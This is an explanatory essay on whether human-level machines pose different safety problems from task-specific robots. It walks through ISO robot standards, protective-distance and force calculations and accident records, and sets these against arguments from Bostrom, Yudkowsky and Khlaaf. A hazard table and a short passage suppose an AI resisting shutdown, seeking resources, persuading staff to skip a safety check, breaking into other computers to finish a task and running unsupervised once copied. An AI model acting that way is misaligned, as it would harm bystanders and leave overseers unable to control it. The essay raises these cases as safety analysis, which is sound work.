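# Would human-level machines pose different safety problems from task-specific robots?

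## Task-specific robots, general-purpose robots and human-level machines

A task-specific robot, such as a welding arm, warehouse sorter or robot vacuum cleaner, does one job, or a few related jobs, in conditions its designers foresaw. Engineers have an established procedure for making these robots safe. They state what the machine is for, list the ways it could hurt someone, estimate the danger, reduce it and test the result. A human-level machine, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match a competent adult across nearly all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A general-purpose robot falls between the two. It runs on a general AI model and can attempt many tasks that people describe in ordinary language. Researchers disagree about whether the engineers' procedure, with enough extra care, would also protect people from a human-level machine, or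 whether it depends on assumptions that would not hold for such a machine.

### Hazard, risk, safety and alignment

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a hazard as a potential source of harm. A swinging robot arm is a hazard even when nobody is near it. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A heavy arm behind a locked fence may therefore carry a similar risk to a light arm beside a worker, because the heavy arm would rarely hit anyone but could injure them badly, while the light arm would hit people more often but do less harm. A system can be safe and still carry some risk. Feakins and colleagues, who study the assurance of dangerous systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, describe the aim as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The context matters because an arm that is safe in a fenced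 cell can be unsafe in a nursery.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers or users intend. The term is unnecessary for an arm that stacks boxes, because an engineer can treat wrongly stacked boxes as a fault and correct the program. It becomes useful when a system chooses its own steps toward a goal, since the system can then carry out every step competently and still pursue the wrong goal. Alignment does not guarantee safety. A well-aligned robot can still drop a kettle on someone, or faithfully serve a user who means harm.

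A specification states what a machine is meant to do, using rules, rewards or instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats defining a system's purpose and checking that the system works as specified as separate research problems. A machine can pass the check and still do harm if its makers defined the purpose badly.

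### What "AI safety" covers

The meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions of the field. The first includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, whether a biased hiring program or a large-scale cyberattack. The second includes only research on catastrophic harms from future systems. The third treats the field as a branch of safety engineering and includes only work that uses methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis.

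Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the first. They argue that a definition of the field should explain why its research programs belong together and should help to reduce harm. The catastrophic conception does poorly at explaining what unites the field because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and because small and large harms often share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in its training data. The engineering conception would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to act against people, a question that engineering methods handle badly. Either restriction would also automatically give some useful research lower priority. They answer the worry that a broad definition would deprive work on catastrophe of resources by arguing that such work would lose only its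 automatic priority and would have to compete on merit. They suspect that it would not come out ahead, but they offer no estimate to support this.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make two claims that bear on robots and human-level machines, and the two are in tension. They write that many catastrophic risks are "scaled up" versions of risks that researchers already study, but also that harms from autonomous, agentic AI (systems that take long sequences of actions toward a goal without supervision) have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They do not argue for the second claim, and elsewhere they class research on badly specified rewards as hazard identification, which is ordinary engineering work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places unreliability and loss of human control together under "risks from malfunctions", but this grouping does not show that the same remedy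 works for both. The broad conception suits the comparison best because it counts both a crushed hand and a disabled power grid as harms and leaves open whether engineering methods can prevent both.

### Three example machines

A packing arm bolted to a factory floor lifts boxes from a conveyor belt and stacks them on a pallet, and it is programmed to do nothing else. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes most robots this way, as trained to do one specific task over and over.

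The general-purpose robot moves about, has two arms, takes spoken orders and is controlled by a general AI model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a good example. When someone asked a humanoid to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, it walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin. A reasoning model observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model turns images and words into motor commands. Together they can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, without anyone programming the movements beforehand.

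The human-level machine has the same body as the general-purpose robot, so strength and speed don't affect the comparison. Its controller can do cognitive work of all kinds as well as a competent adult. It could keep a firm's accounts, learn an unfamiliar trade from a manual or spot the flaw in its supervisor's plan. It also has network access, and anyone who holds its files can copy it. These two features need separate treatment because neither is a form of intelligence. Anyone can copy the packing arm's program too, though the copy can only stack boxes. A general-purpose robot may also be online. For example, Gemini Robotics 2.5, the successor to the model in Parada's demonstration, runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

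Developers might reach human-level intelligence in three main ways. They could train a model on text, video and demonstrations that people have produced. They could design methods of reasoning and learning from scratch, without imitating people. Or they could copy a brain in software closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would.

### Differences in degree and in kind

Two machines differ in degree, for safety purposes, if the same safety method works for both, even if one requires more effort or stricter thresholds. They differ in kind if the method fails for one of them because it relies on an assumption that is false for that machine. For example, a garden fence that contains a terrier can be made taller to contain a wolfhound, but containing a parrot requires a roof, because a fence of any height works only if the animal cannot fly.

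A difference in kind means that the old method no longer works, whether the danger is larger or smaller. A fence that holds a wolfhound won't hold a parrot, though the parrot is much less dangerous. The test applies to one method at a time, since a closed door holds both animals. A human-level machine might likewise break one step of the engineers' procedure and leave the next intact. A difference in degree can also grow into a difference in kind. If a dog can push over any fence its owner is able to build, fencing no longer works, even though the dog differs from a terrier only in size and strength.

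### Robots in late 2026

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 new ones that year, 59 percent of them in China. The federation's first count of humanoid sales was about 7,000 in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data to improve AI models. Carmakers were running pilots with at most a few dozen humanoids per plant.

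Forecasts for 2026 are far higher. Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoid shipments, and *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of about 82,000. Part of the difference may be that the federation doesn't count consumer and military humanoids. None of these figures measures the number of general-purpose robots, because a robot's shape does not determine what controls it. A humanoid can run a narrow program, while the model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* can control anything from a tabletop robot to a full humanoid.

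Innovation Post, an Italian trade outlet, reports Google DeepMind's performance results for one such model, Gemini Robotics 2, which the company released in July 2026. The last row, on Gemini Robotics 2.5, comes from Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

| Model | Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Apollo humanoid | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
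| | | Picking objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | | Picking objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | | Picking objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| | | Closing a garbage bag | 44% |
| | | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| | Franka Duo, two arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | | Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | | General pick-and-place | 74.2% |
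| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Apollo 2 humanoid | Sorting metal brackets in car plants | 96% |

A person who can unscrew a light bulb can nearly always screw one in, but this robot's success at unscrewing a bulb is little evidence that it can screw one in. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the machines were also slow and paused over movements that people make without thinking. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal.

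Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10. At working Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 robots took brackets out of bins of loose parts and laid them on trays in the order each vehicle required. DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory and found success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than before, depending on the task. Those gains are relative, so a task that had succeeded 40 percent of the time would now succeed 52 to 80 percent of the time.

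The robots reached 96 percent, the best figure in the table, on a single repetitive job after a few weeks of additional training, according to the head of Apptronik, which makes them. A general model did best when it worked much as a task-specific robot does. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, acknowledges that developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things, UA.News reported. Rao expects the last 4 percent to be hard. Even a 1 percent error rate can matter, because a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day, as Rachman and colleagues point out.

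General AI models have gone much further in work that needs no hands. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's general model, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. That same autumn, a robot still fumbled one sorting attempt in 25. A general language model, Gemini 4 Argon, supervises the decisions of robots that run Gemini Robotics 2.5, according to Infobae, so a robot's planning can improve quickly while its manual skill lags behind.

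### When human-level machines might arrive

Some researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day had achieved the most important parts of general intelligence, despite their flaws. Others expect AGI soon. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. In November, another founder, Shane Legg, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026.

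These people are not all forecasting the same event. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mainly look for breadth and tolerate errors, whereas full automation would require machines reliable enough to replace the people who do the work now. Robots would also need capable bodies. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years. Three years earlier, Tan had thought this would probably not happen in their lifetime. A human-level machine could well exist first as software and acquire a capable body later.

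### Positions on the safety question

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that making a generally intelligent machine safe is a different kind of problem from making a task-specific one safe. Feakins and colleagues maintain that established safety engineering methods also apply to the most capable AI systems, and that AI developers have so far borrowed too little from them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider AI a normal technology that people can control by largely familiar means. Other researchers expect almost any sufficiently capable machine to seek resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve nearly any goal. Some think the safety problems depend mostly on how the machine is made, because one with a copied brain or human motives might pose the same problems that people already pose to one another.

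## How a task-specific robot is made safe

Engineers who install the packing arm work mainly from two standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Safety of machinery* (2010), usually called ISO 12100, contains a general procedure for machines with moving parts. *Robotics* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, covers complete robot installations in factories, while the first part covers the arm alone. The standard is split this way because a manufacturer sells an arm with no tool and no job, and another company, the integrator, adds a gripper, a conveyor, a program and a fence. Nobody can judge the safety of the bare arm, since it might later carry hot metal bolts or boxes of tissues.

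Under ISO 12100, engineers define the machine's limits, identify its hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce any risk that is not acceptable. They then repeat the process, because a new safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, a powered gate keeps people away from a robot arm but can close on someone's fingers.

ISO's second draft revision of this standard failed a vote in October 2025, and a third draft went out for public comment in August 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. The failed draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the steps of the 2010 edition and gives much of the reasoning behind them.

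### Limits and hazards

The limits describe what the machine is for, who will be near it, how far it can move and how long its parts should last. The packing arm's limits might say that it handles cardboard boxes of up to 15 kg at one conveyor and one pallet, works indoors around trained adult staff, has a reach of two metres and gets new gripper pads every year. The limits also include foreseeable misuse, which ISO defines as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a worker will eventually lean in to straighten a crooked box without stopping the arm, so the engineers have to plan for it.

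ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes household robots, medical robots and service robots that the public can approach, as well as the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a moving platform (ISO, 2025). A separate draft standard covers robots that have to balance.

Engineers look for hazards by going through every task that brings a person near the machine, from installation to scrapping. The packing arm mostly works alone during normal production, so most of these tasks are jobs like programming it, clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or replacing a motor. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), groups the hazards into types such as impact, crushing, flying parts, electric shock, burst hoses and tripping.

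Engineers then rate each combination of task and hazard by the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed, and whether a person could get out of the way. An assessment of the packing arm might include entries like these, with invented but realistic ratings:

| Task | Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Chance of escape | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past during production | Arm hits head or chest | Possibly fatal | Frequent | Poor | Fence and interlocked gate |
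| Clearing a jammed box | Arm restarts and pins the worker | Possibly fatal | Every shift | Poor | Stop that lasts until someone resets it from outside |
| Teaching a new stacking pattern | Arm moves the wrong way | Serious | A few times a year | Good at low speed | Speed limit and hand-held enabling switch |
| Working beside the cell | Gripper drops a box | Moderate | Frequent | Poor | Gripper that stays closed when power fails |
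| Replacing a motor | Shock, or the arm falls | Possibly fatal | Rare | Poor | Locked power switch and a prop under the arm |

These ratings are judgments. ISO's draft acknowledges that in many cases only a qualitative estimate is possible, and advises engineers to focus on reducing risk rather than estimating it with absolute precision. It also warns them not to assume a risk is low because there have been few accidents.

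### Design, safeguards and instructions

ISO 12100 requires engineers to first try to design a risk out, then add safeguards, and only then rely on instructions. ISO explained in a 2003 text, which later became part of ISO 12100, that a safer design usually stays safe, whereas even good safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions.

Designers of the packing arm could make it lighter or slower, round off the gripper and fit steel blocks that stop it from swinging towards the aisle. They could widen a gap so that a hand passes through freely, or narrow it so that no hand gets in. They could also put the grease points outside the fence, so that nobody has to go in to reach them. Engineers can remove a hazard altogether only at this design stage. But the arm still has to lift 15 kg boxes quickly enough to be worth buying, so a good deal of danger remains.

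Safeguards deal with most of the rest. A fence surrounds the cell, and opening its gate trips a switch that stops the arm. Closing the gate must not restart the arm, because someone could still be inside. The person who teaches the arm a new pattern has to stand close to it, so the arm is limited to 250 mm/s and moves only while that person holds an enabling switch in its middle position. Letting go of the switch stops the arm, and so does squeezing it harder, as a frightened person may do.

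Instructions address the risks that remain after design and safeguards. They explain, for example, how to lock off the power before repairs and what training the staff need. ISO's draft does not allow instructions to replace design measures or safeguards that engineers could have provided.

### Performance levels

A gate switch is useless if it has failed and nobody knows. ISO 13849-1, a standard for control systems, therefore grades safety functions from level a to level e by how often they fail dangerously. A safety function is a part of the control system that exists only to prevent harm, and a dangerous failure leaves it unable to do so. The average rate is between 0.1 and 1 dangerous failures per million hours at level d, and between 3 and 10 at level b.

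If the packing arm runs for 5,000 hours a year, a level d function would fail dangerously once in 200 to 2,000 years, and a level b function once in roughly 20 to 67 years. If each of the world's five million industrial robots had a single level d function and ran for the same hours, there would be 2,500 to 25,000 dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a broken gate switch, for example, causes an injury only if someone walks in and the arm reaches them before anyone has found the fault.

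The risk assessment also determines the performance level that a safety function must reach. In OSHA's method, which follows the previous edition of the robot standard, the ratings for severity, exposure and escape are combined into a risk level, which sets the required performance level. A function that protects people from a fatal blow therefore needs better components, more self-checking or a second circuit.

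### What the 2025 revision changed

ISO published the new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (The Robot Report, 2025). The 2011 edition required every industrial robot to meet the same reliability level, level d, with circuits that keep working after any single fault. That suited a large welding robot but was excessive for a very weak robot. The revision replaced most of this blanket rule with a list of safety functions, each with its own default level, according to *The new standards for industrial robots* (IBF Solutions), by standards committee member Matthias Umbreit.

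Level d is the default for the protective stop, which the gate switch triggers, and for the function that keeps the arm below 250 mm/s during teaching. The emergency stop defaults to the lower level c, probably because it depends on someone seeing the danger and pressing a button, and so serves as a backup. To depart from a default, an engineer must carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment.

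The revision also divides robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, give the conditions for Class I, all of which a robot must meet:

- its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less;
- the tool end cannot exceed 250 mm/s;
- the arm cannot exert more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

Every other robot, including the packing arm, belongs to Class II. The thresholds apply to what the arm could do with no safety function limiting it. A powerful arm whose software limits it to 50 newtons is still in Class II, because the software might fail. Ten kilograms moving at 250 mm/s carry about 0.3 joules, roughly the energy of an apple that has fallen 30 cm. A larger arm with 200 kg of moving mass would carry 400 joules at 2 m/s.

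Safety functions on a Class I robot need to reach only level b, which can create unexpected work for an integrator. Ferraro and colleagues consider a protective stop that depends on two parts in series, a level b circuit in the arm and a level c circuit in the gripper. If the engineer knows the levels but not the exact failure rates, the whole stop can count as level b at most. For a dangerous job, the integrator would have to improve the arm's circuit or add a separate safety function outside it. Ferraro and colleagues also point out that the standard does not specify which features would make a Class I robot suitable for high-risk work.

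ISO also added cybersecurity requirements and moved most of ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, into ISO 10218. It dropped the term "collaborative robot" because, in its view, only a particular application can be collaborative. For example, a gentle arm that may be safe when handing someone a sponge is not safe with a scalpel.

### Working out the protective distance

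The new edition sets out three ways for people and robots to share a space. A worker can guide the arm by hand, the arm can slow down or stop as a person approaches, or engineers can limit its force so that contact does no injury. Stopping for an approaching person works only if a sensor detects that person early enough, since neither the person nor the arm stops at once. ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for the distance required, and ISO 10218 now covers it in a mandatory annex. With constant speeds, the formula is:

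*Protective distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + allowances*

Suppose a person walks towards the packing arm at 1.6 m/s, the usual design value for walking, while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The sensor and controller take 0.1 s to react. The arm then needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop.

- The person keeps walking for the whole 0.4 s and covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
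- The arm keeps its full speed for the first 0.1 s and covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m.
- The arm travels another 0.15 m while braking.

The total is 0.89 m, without allowances for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, or for how far a body part can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts. ISO 13855, the standard for placing safeguards, sets an allowance of 0.85 m for light beams too widely spaced to detect a hand, which would bring the distance to 1.74 m.

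The required distance depends heavily on the arm's speed. If the arm moved at 2 m/s and braked equally hard, it would need 0.6 s and 0.6 m to stop, and the distance before allowances would grow to 1.92 m. At 250 mm/s, the distance would be about 0.31 m. An arm that slows as people approach can therefore share a much smaller space with them. One weakness of the calculation is that people sometimes run. Someone running at 3 m/s would need 1.45 m, and would reach the arm before it stopped if engineers had allowed only 0.89 m.

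### How hard a robot may press

When engineers expect a robot to touch people, they have to limit its force and pressure instead of its distance from them. They treat a trapped hand differently from a shoulder that the robot's arm knocks aside, because the trapped hand cannot move away.

The 50-newton limit for Class I robots comes from research on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a flat metal surface of 1.4 cm² against different parts of the body to find the point at which pressure began to hurt. Ferraro and colleagues explain that 50 newtons is below that point for every body area in the study. The test method in ISO 10218 assumes a smaller contact area of 0.5 cm², which gives a maximum pressure of 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 newtons per square centimetre, also below the onset of pain. The limit is cautious because pain normally begins well before injury. However, Ferraro and colleagues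 found that another passage of the standard inconsistently gives the minimum area as 1 cm², which would halve the calculated pressure.

A force limit protects people only if the tool's shape is also controlled. Fifty newtons on a blade that touches a hundredth of a square centimetre produce 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, fifty times the pressure in the standard's calculation. OSHA likewise warns that robots that can carry only 3 kg may look harmless but still do very dangerous jobs.

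### Validation

Before production starts, engineers check that the finished cell does what the assessment requires. For the packing arm, they would open each gate while the arm is running, interrupt each light beam, and cut the power to see whether the gripper holds its box. They would also measure the stopping time and distance with the heaviest box at full speed and full reach, because the protective distance depends on both. If the cell allowed the arm to touch people, they would press it against a force gauge. The packing arm has few enough safety functions for engineers to test them one by one, whereas the makers of self-driving cars need long road trials to estimate how often their vehicles crash.

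After installation, OSHA expects employers to repeat the checks periodically and recommends comparing checksums, short numbers that change if someone alters the safety settings. It also calls for a separate risk assessment for each installation, even where two arms are identical, because one may stand near a wall where it could trap a worker and the other beside a busy walkway.

### The accident record

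Robert Williams, who worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, was the first person known to have died in a robot accident. In January 1979, he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts, and the arm of an automated transfer vehicle struck him. In 1981, Kenji Urada, an engineer at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, went in to repair a robot without fully shutting it down, and its arm pushed him against another machine. OSHA's *Robotics* still cites a similar case, which US investigators published in 1984, in which a worker entered a robot's range to do maintenance and the back of the robot pinned the worker against a steel pole that had been installed for safety.

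In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 deaths. That is fewer than two a year, compared with roughly 5,000 annual deaths from all work injuries in the country. About four-fifths of the 41 involved stationary robots, and in a similar share a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Layne found the cases by searching for keywords in death records, so the count misses any death whose record does not mention a robot. The study gives no death rate because nobody knows how many hours people spent near robots in those years.

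OSHA summarises studies from Sweden and Japan that found the same pattern in accidents generally. Many happened during installation, testing, programming and repair, when people work inside the fence. In one of OSHA's examples, a service worker wiped the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the path was clear, and the robot resumed its program and hit the worker. No component had failed, but the engineers had not planned for someone cleaning that reflector with the robot switched on.

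The record of deaths supports the procedure in one respect, because nearly every cause has a familiar remedy, such as a better fence, a locked power switch or a reset button outside the cell. It is weaker evidence that the procedure kept deaths low, because most robots in those years worked behind fences with few people nearby, and no comparable group of factories operated without the standards.

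### Assumptions behind the procedure

Because the packing arm has only one job, engineers can list who will come near it and why. If the box or gripper changes, they revisit the assessment. The reflector accident happened because they had missed one task out of perhaps a few dozen, and they could add it to the list afterwards.

*The machine's reach and energy have limits.* The packing arm cannot hurt anyone beyond its reach unless it drops or throws something. Engineers can measure its top speed, heaviest load and stopping distance, and they need those figures to calculate the 0.89 m distance and decide where to put the fence.

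*The controller has no reason to defeat its safeguards.* The packing arm's program contains nothing about the fence and no aim that the fence could obstruct. However often an open gate stops the arm, it will never try another way round. People sometimes do have a reason, so ISO's draft requires engineers to consider whether anyone has an incentive to defeat a safeguard, for instance because it slows production or prevents a task. It also requires them to design safeguards that interfere with the work as little as possible. The procedure can therefore cope with someone who works around a safeguard, provided that engineers can predict how. Under the draft, the assessment does not cover misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable, except for cyberattacks.

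*Engineers can count failures and correct them.* Switches, relays and brakes wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure, and a performance level depends on those rates. Failure rates describe software less well, because a programming error does not occur at random. It appears every time the same conditions recur, so engineers rely on careful development and testing to keep errors out. The draft lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence as a possible cause of malfunction, alongside software errors and power faults. When the packing arm goes wrong, though, it stays as it was while someone finds the fault, and it does nothing to prevent the repair.

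## Setting the limits of the machine and listing its hazards

The packing arm's limits restrict it to a few dozen tasks, so engineers only have to check those for hazards. A general-purpose robot has no fixed set of tasks, and a human-level machine could take on tasks that nobody gave it.

### Three hazard lists

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the hazards listed below for the general-purpose robot, using the example of a household machine that cooks, cleans and makes repairs. The human-level machine has the same body, so it shares all of those hazards. Its additional hazards are illustrations, although AI agents have already broken into another company's computers.

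| Machine | Hazard | Who could come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Packing arm | Hits someone inside the fence | One worker, within two metres |
| | Drops a 15 kg box | Someone beside the cell |
| | Keeps moving after a gate switch fails | The next person to go in |
| General-purpose robot | Mixes bleach with ammonia while cleaning | Everyone in the room |
| | Serves peanuts to a guest with an allergy | The guest |
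| | Leaves a blanket on a space heater | Everyone in the building |
| | Turns off the power outside planned maintenance | Anyone who depends on it |
| | Obeys someone who wants to hurt or spy on the occupants | The occupants |
| Human-level machine | Misreads an instruction and pays out a firm's money | Staff, owners and creditors |
| | Talks an employee into skipping a safety check | Whoever the check protected |
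| | Hires people elsewhere to do what its own body cannot | People who have never been near it |
| | Breaks into another organisation's computers to finish a task | That organisation and its customers |
| | Runs unsupervised after someone copies its files | Nobody can say in advance |

The packing arm's reach and energy limit the harm it can do, even through hazards that engineers failed to list. When engineers overlooked the worker who cleaned a robot's light sensor, the person harmed was still within the robot's reach.

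A general-purpose robot may be weaker than the packing arm, but it can do harm with the energy and chemicals already in the building. Its list of hazards extends to whatever someone can ask it to do there. Sinha and colleagues explain why this is hard to handle mathematically. Roboticists traditionally define a machine as safe if *x(t)*, the physical state of the robot and its surroundings at time *t*, never enters a set of unsafe states *F*. For the packing arm, *F* contains every state in which the arm is moving and a person is closer than the protective distance, and sensors can measure both. For the peanuts, *x* would have to include what is in the bowl, who will eat from it and what they are allergic to. The harm may also come hours after the mistake, for example if the robot lays a blanket on a cold heater and a timer switches the heater on that evening.

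Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. *ARGOS* (2026), a proposal for generating robot safety requirements automatically, makes a similar objection to hazard analyses that start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", because a user's instruction can produce behaviour that the list doesn't cover.

Not every added hazard comes from generality. Sinha and colleagues' example of a robot invading someone's privacy is a Roomba that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. A Roomba only vacuums floors, but this one could invade her privacy because it had a camera and went into private rooms.

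The human-level machine's additional hazards come from its network access and its conversations with people. If its owners disconnected it and bolted it down inside the packing arm's fence, its list of hazards would be nearly the same as the packing arm's, apart from what it might persuade the workers to do. The length of the list therefore depends on access at least as much as on intelligence. Intelligence determines how much a machine can do with the access it has. For example, a machine that can keep accounts could use a bank password to empty a bank account, which the packing arm's program could not do.

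### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on unforeseen contexts

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare designing a robot arm that doesn't crush people to designing a flame-retardant sofa. The arm needs new programming, but it raises no new ethical problem. They consider designing a machine that works across many unpredictable contexts a "qualitatively different class of problem".

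Their argument starts with the example of a toaster. Its designers imagine bread, a heating element and what the element will do to the bread. Nothing inside the toaster represents the purpose of making toast, which exists only in the designers' minds. If someone puts a cloth in the slot, the toaster heats it, and it may catch fire. Nuclear engineers work in the same way but more thoroughly. They imagine valves failing and cores overheating, and design the reactor so that none of these events is a catastrophe.

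The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not choose its response to every position in advance, because there are far too many positions. And if they had chosen every move themselves, the machine would have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They had to give up predicting its individual moves, but they could justifiably expect that those moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a non-local criterion, because it concerns the moves' distant results instead of the moves themselves.

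A general machine would have to act safely in thousands of contexts, including some that no human has encountered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that any list of good acts could cover them. People do millions of different things to get food, for instance. Those acts share a result, but no short description covers them all. A specification for a general machine would likewise have to refer to results, for example by requiring that the consequences of its actions not harm humans. Engineers can build that property into a machine only if the machine itself can work out the consequences of its actions, which a toaster cannot do.

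Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this puts the engineer in an awkward position, like someone who builds an aeroplane and promises that it is very safe without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. But they see no other guarantee that anyone could give for a general intelligence. Engineers could not check the machine's behaviour in every context, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do. They would also have to treat ethical reasoning as something to engineer.

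### Does Deep Blue already cross the line?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky acknowledge that Deep Blue's programmers, unlike a toaster's designers, could not approve the machine's acts one by one. Yet Deep Blue was task-specific and could not even play checkers. Approving each act in advance therefore stops working long before a machine reaches human-level intelligence.

Yet Deep Blue's programmers didn't need to predict its moves to keep people safe, because it could only output chess moves, and the worst of those would lose a game. The fence around the packing arm also works without any prediction of what the arm will do, since it keeps people away whether or not the program is correct. A reactor's containment building can hold in radioactive material even after a sequence of failures that nobody imagined. Engineers have long combined foresight with physical limits on the damage, but Bostrom and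 Yudkowsky discuss almost only the foresight.

On this view, unpredictable behaviour is only a difference in degree, because engineers can rely more on limiting the damage. The harder problem is that a human-level machine's outputs, such as payments, computer code and advice, would have effects outside a game, and any limit tight enough to make them all harmless would make most of them useless. Nobody has a definition of a well-run household as complete as the definition of winning that Deep Blue's programmers had. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for a machine that is both unpredictable and free to affect the world in many ways. That freedom can increase gradually, from a chess program to a household robot to a machine that runs a company.

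Rules about acts can still help, even if no set of them describes all good behaviour. A robot that may never touch cleaning chemicals cannot mix bleach with ammonia, but it also cannot clean a bathroom properly. Each such rule makes the robot less useful, though an owner might accept a few to prevent the worst accidents.

People already work under specifications that refer to consequences. Parents expect a babysitter to take reasonable care, without listing every permitted act, and this usually works because most adults can foresee ordinary dangers and broadly agree on what counts as harm. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's proposal amounts to building a machine that can also foresee these dangers and broadly shares people's view of harm, but they do not show how anyone could verify that it does.

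### Operating limits for a general model

Developers of self-driving cars deal with unforeseen situations by restricting where and when the car may drive itself. They call these restrictions an operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes this as the set of conditions under which a system is intended to function safely. Experts traditionally write this description by hand early in development. A car's domain might include motorways in clear weather and exclude city streets and snow. The developers still can't predict every lorry that will cut in, but they know which roads to test on and when the car should hand over control or stop.

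Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general AI models need such limits too. Without them, she writes, evaluating a model's safety is "intractable", because it has too many possible applications, each with its own risks. If nobody has stated the conditions in which the model works properly, assessors cannot tell when it has left them.

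Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for use on land, at sea and in the air. She therefore argues that assessors should carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and that they need not first find a way to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

For each use, the assessors would describe the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, the groups that might suffer more than others and the assets at stake. They would then look for hazards in combinations of these. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer program trained on too few images of darker skin misses cancers in some patients. In another, an invalid number spreads through a self-driving car's planning software until the car accelerates out of control. An assessor who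 considered only "image recognition" or "software errors" could easily miss who would be hurt and how.

Khlaaf also disagrees with the emphasis many AI researchers put on alignment, which she regards as a requirement on the system and not as evidence of its safety. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would reply that when a machine acts in unforeseen contexts, engineers can at most hope to verify its aims. Khlaaf's objection still applies, because a robot that pursues exactly what its owner wants can serve peanuts to a guest whose allergy nobody mentioned.

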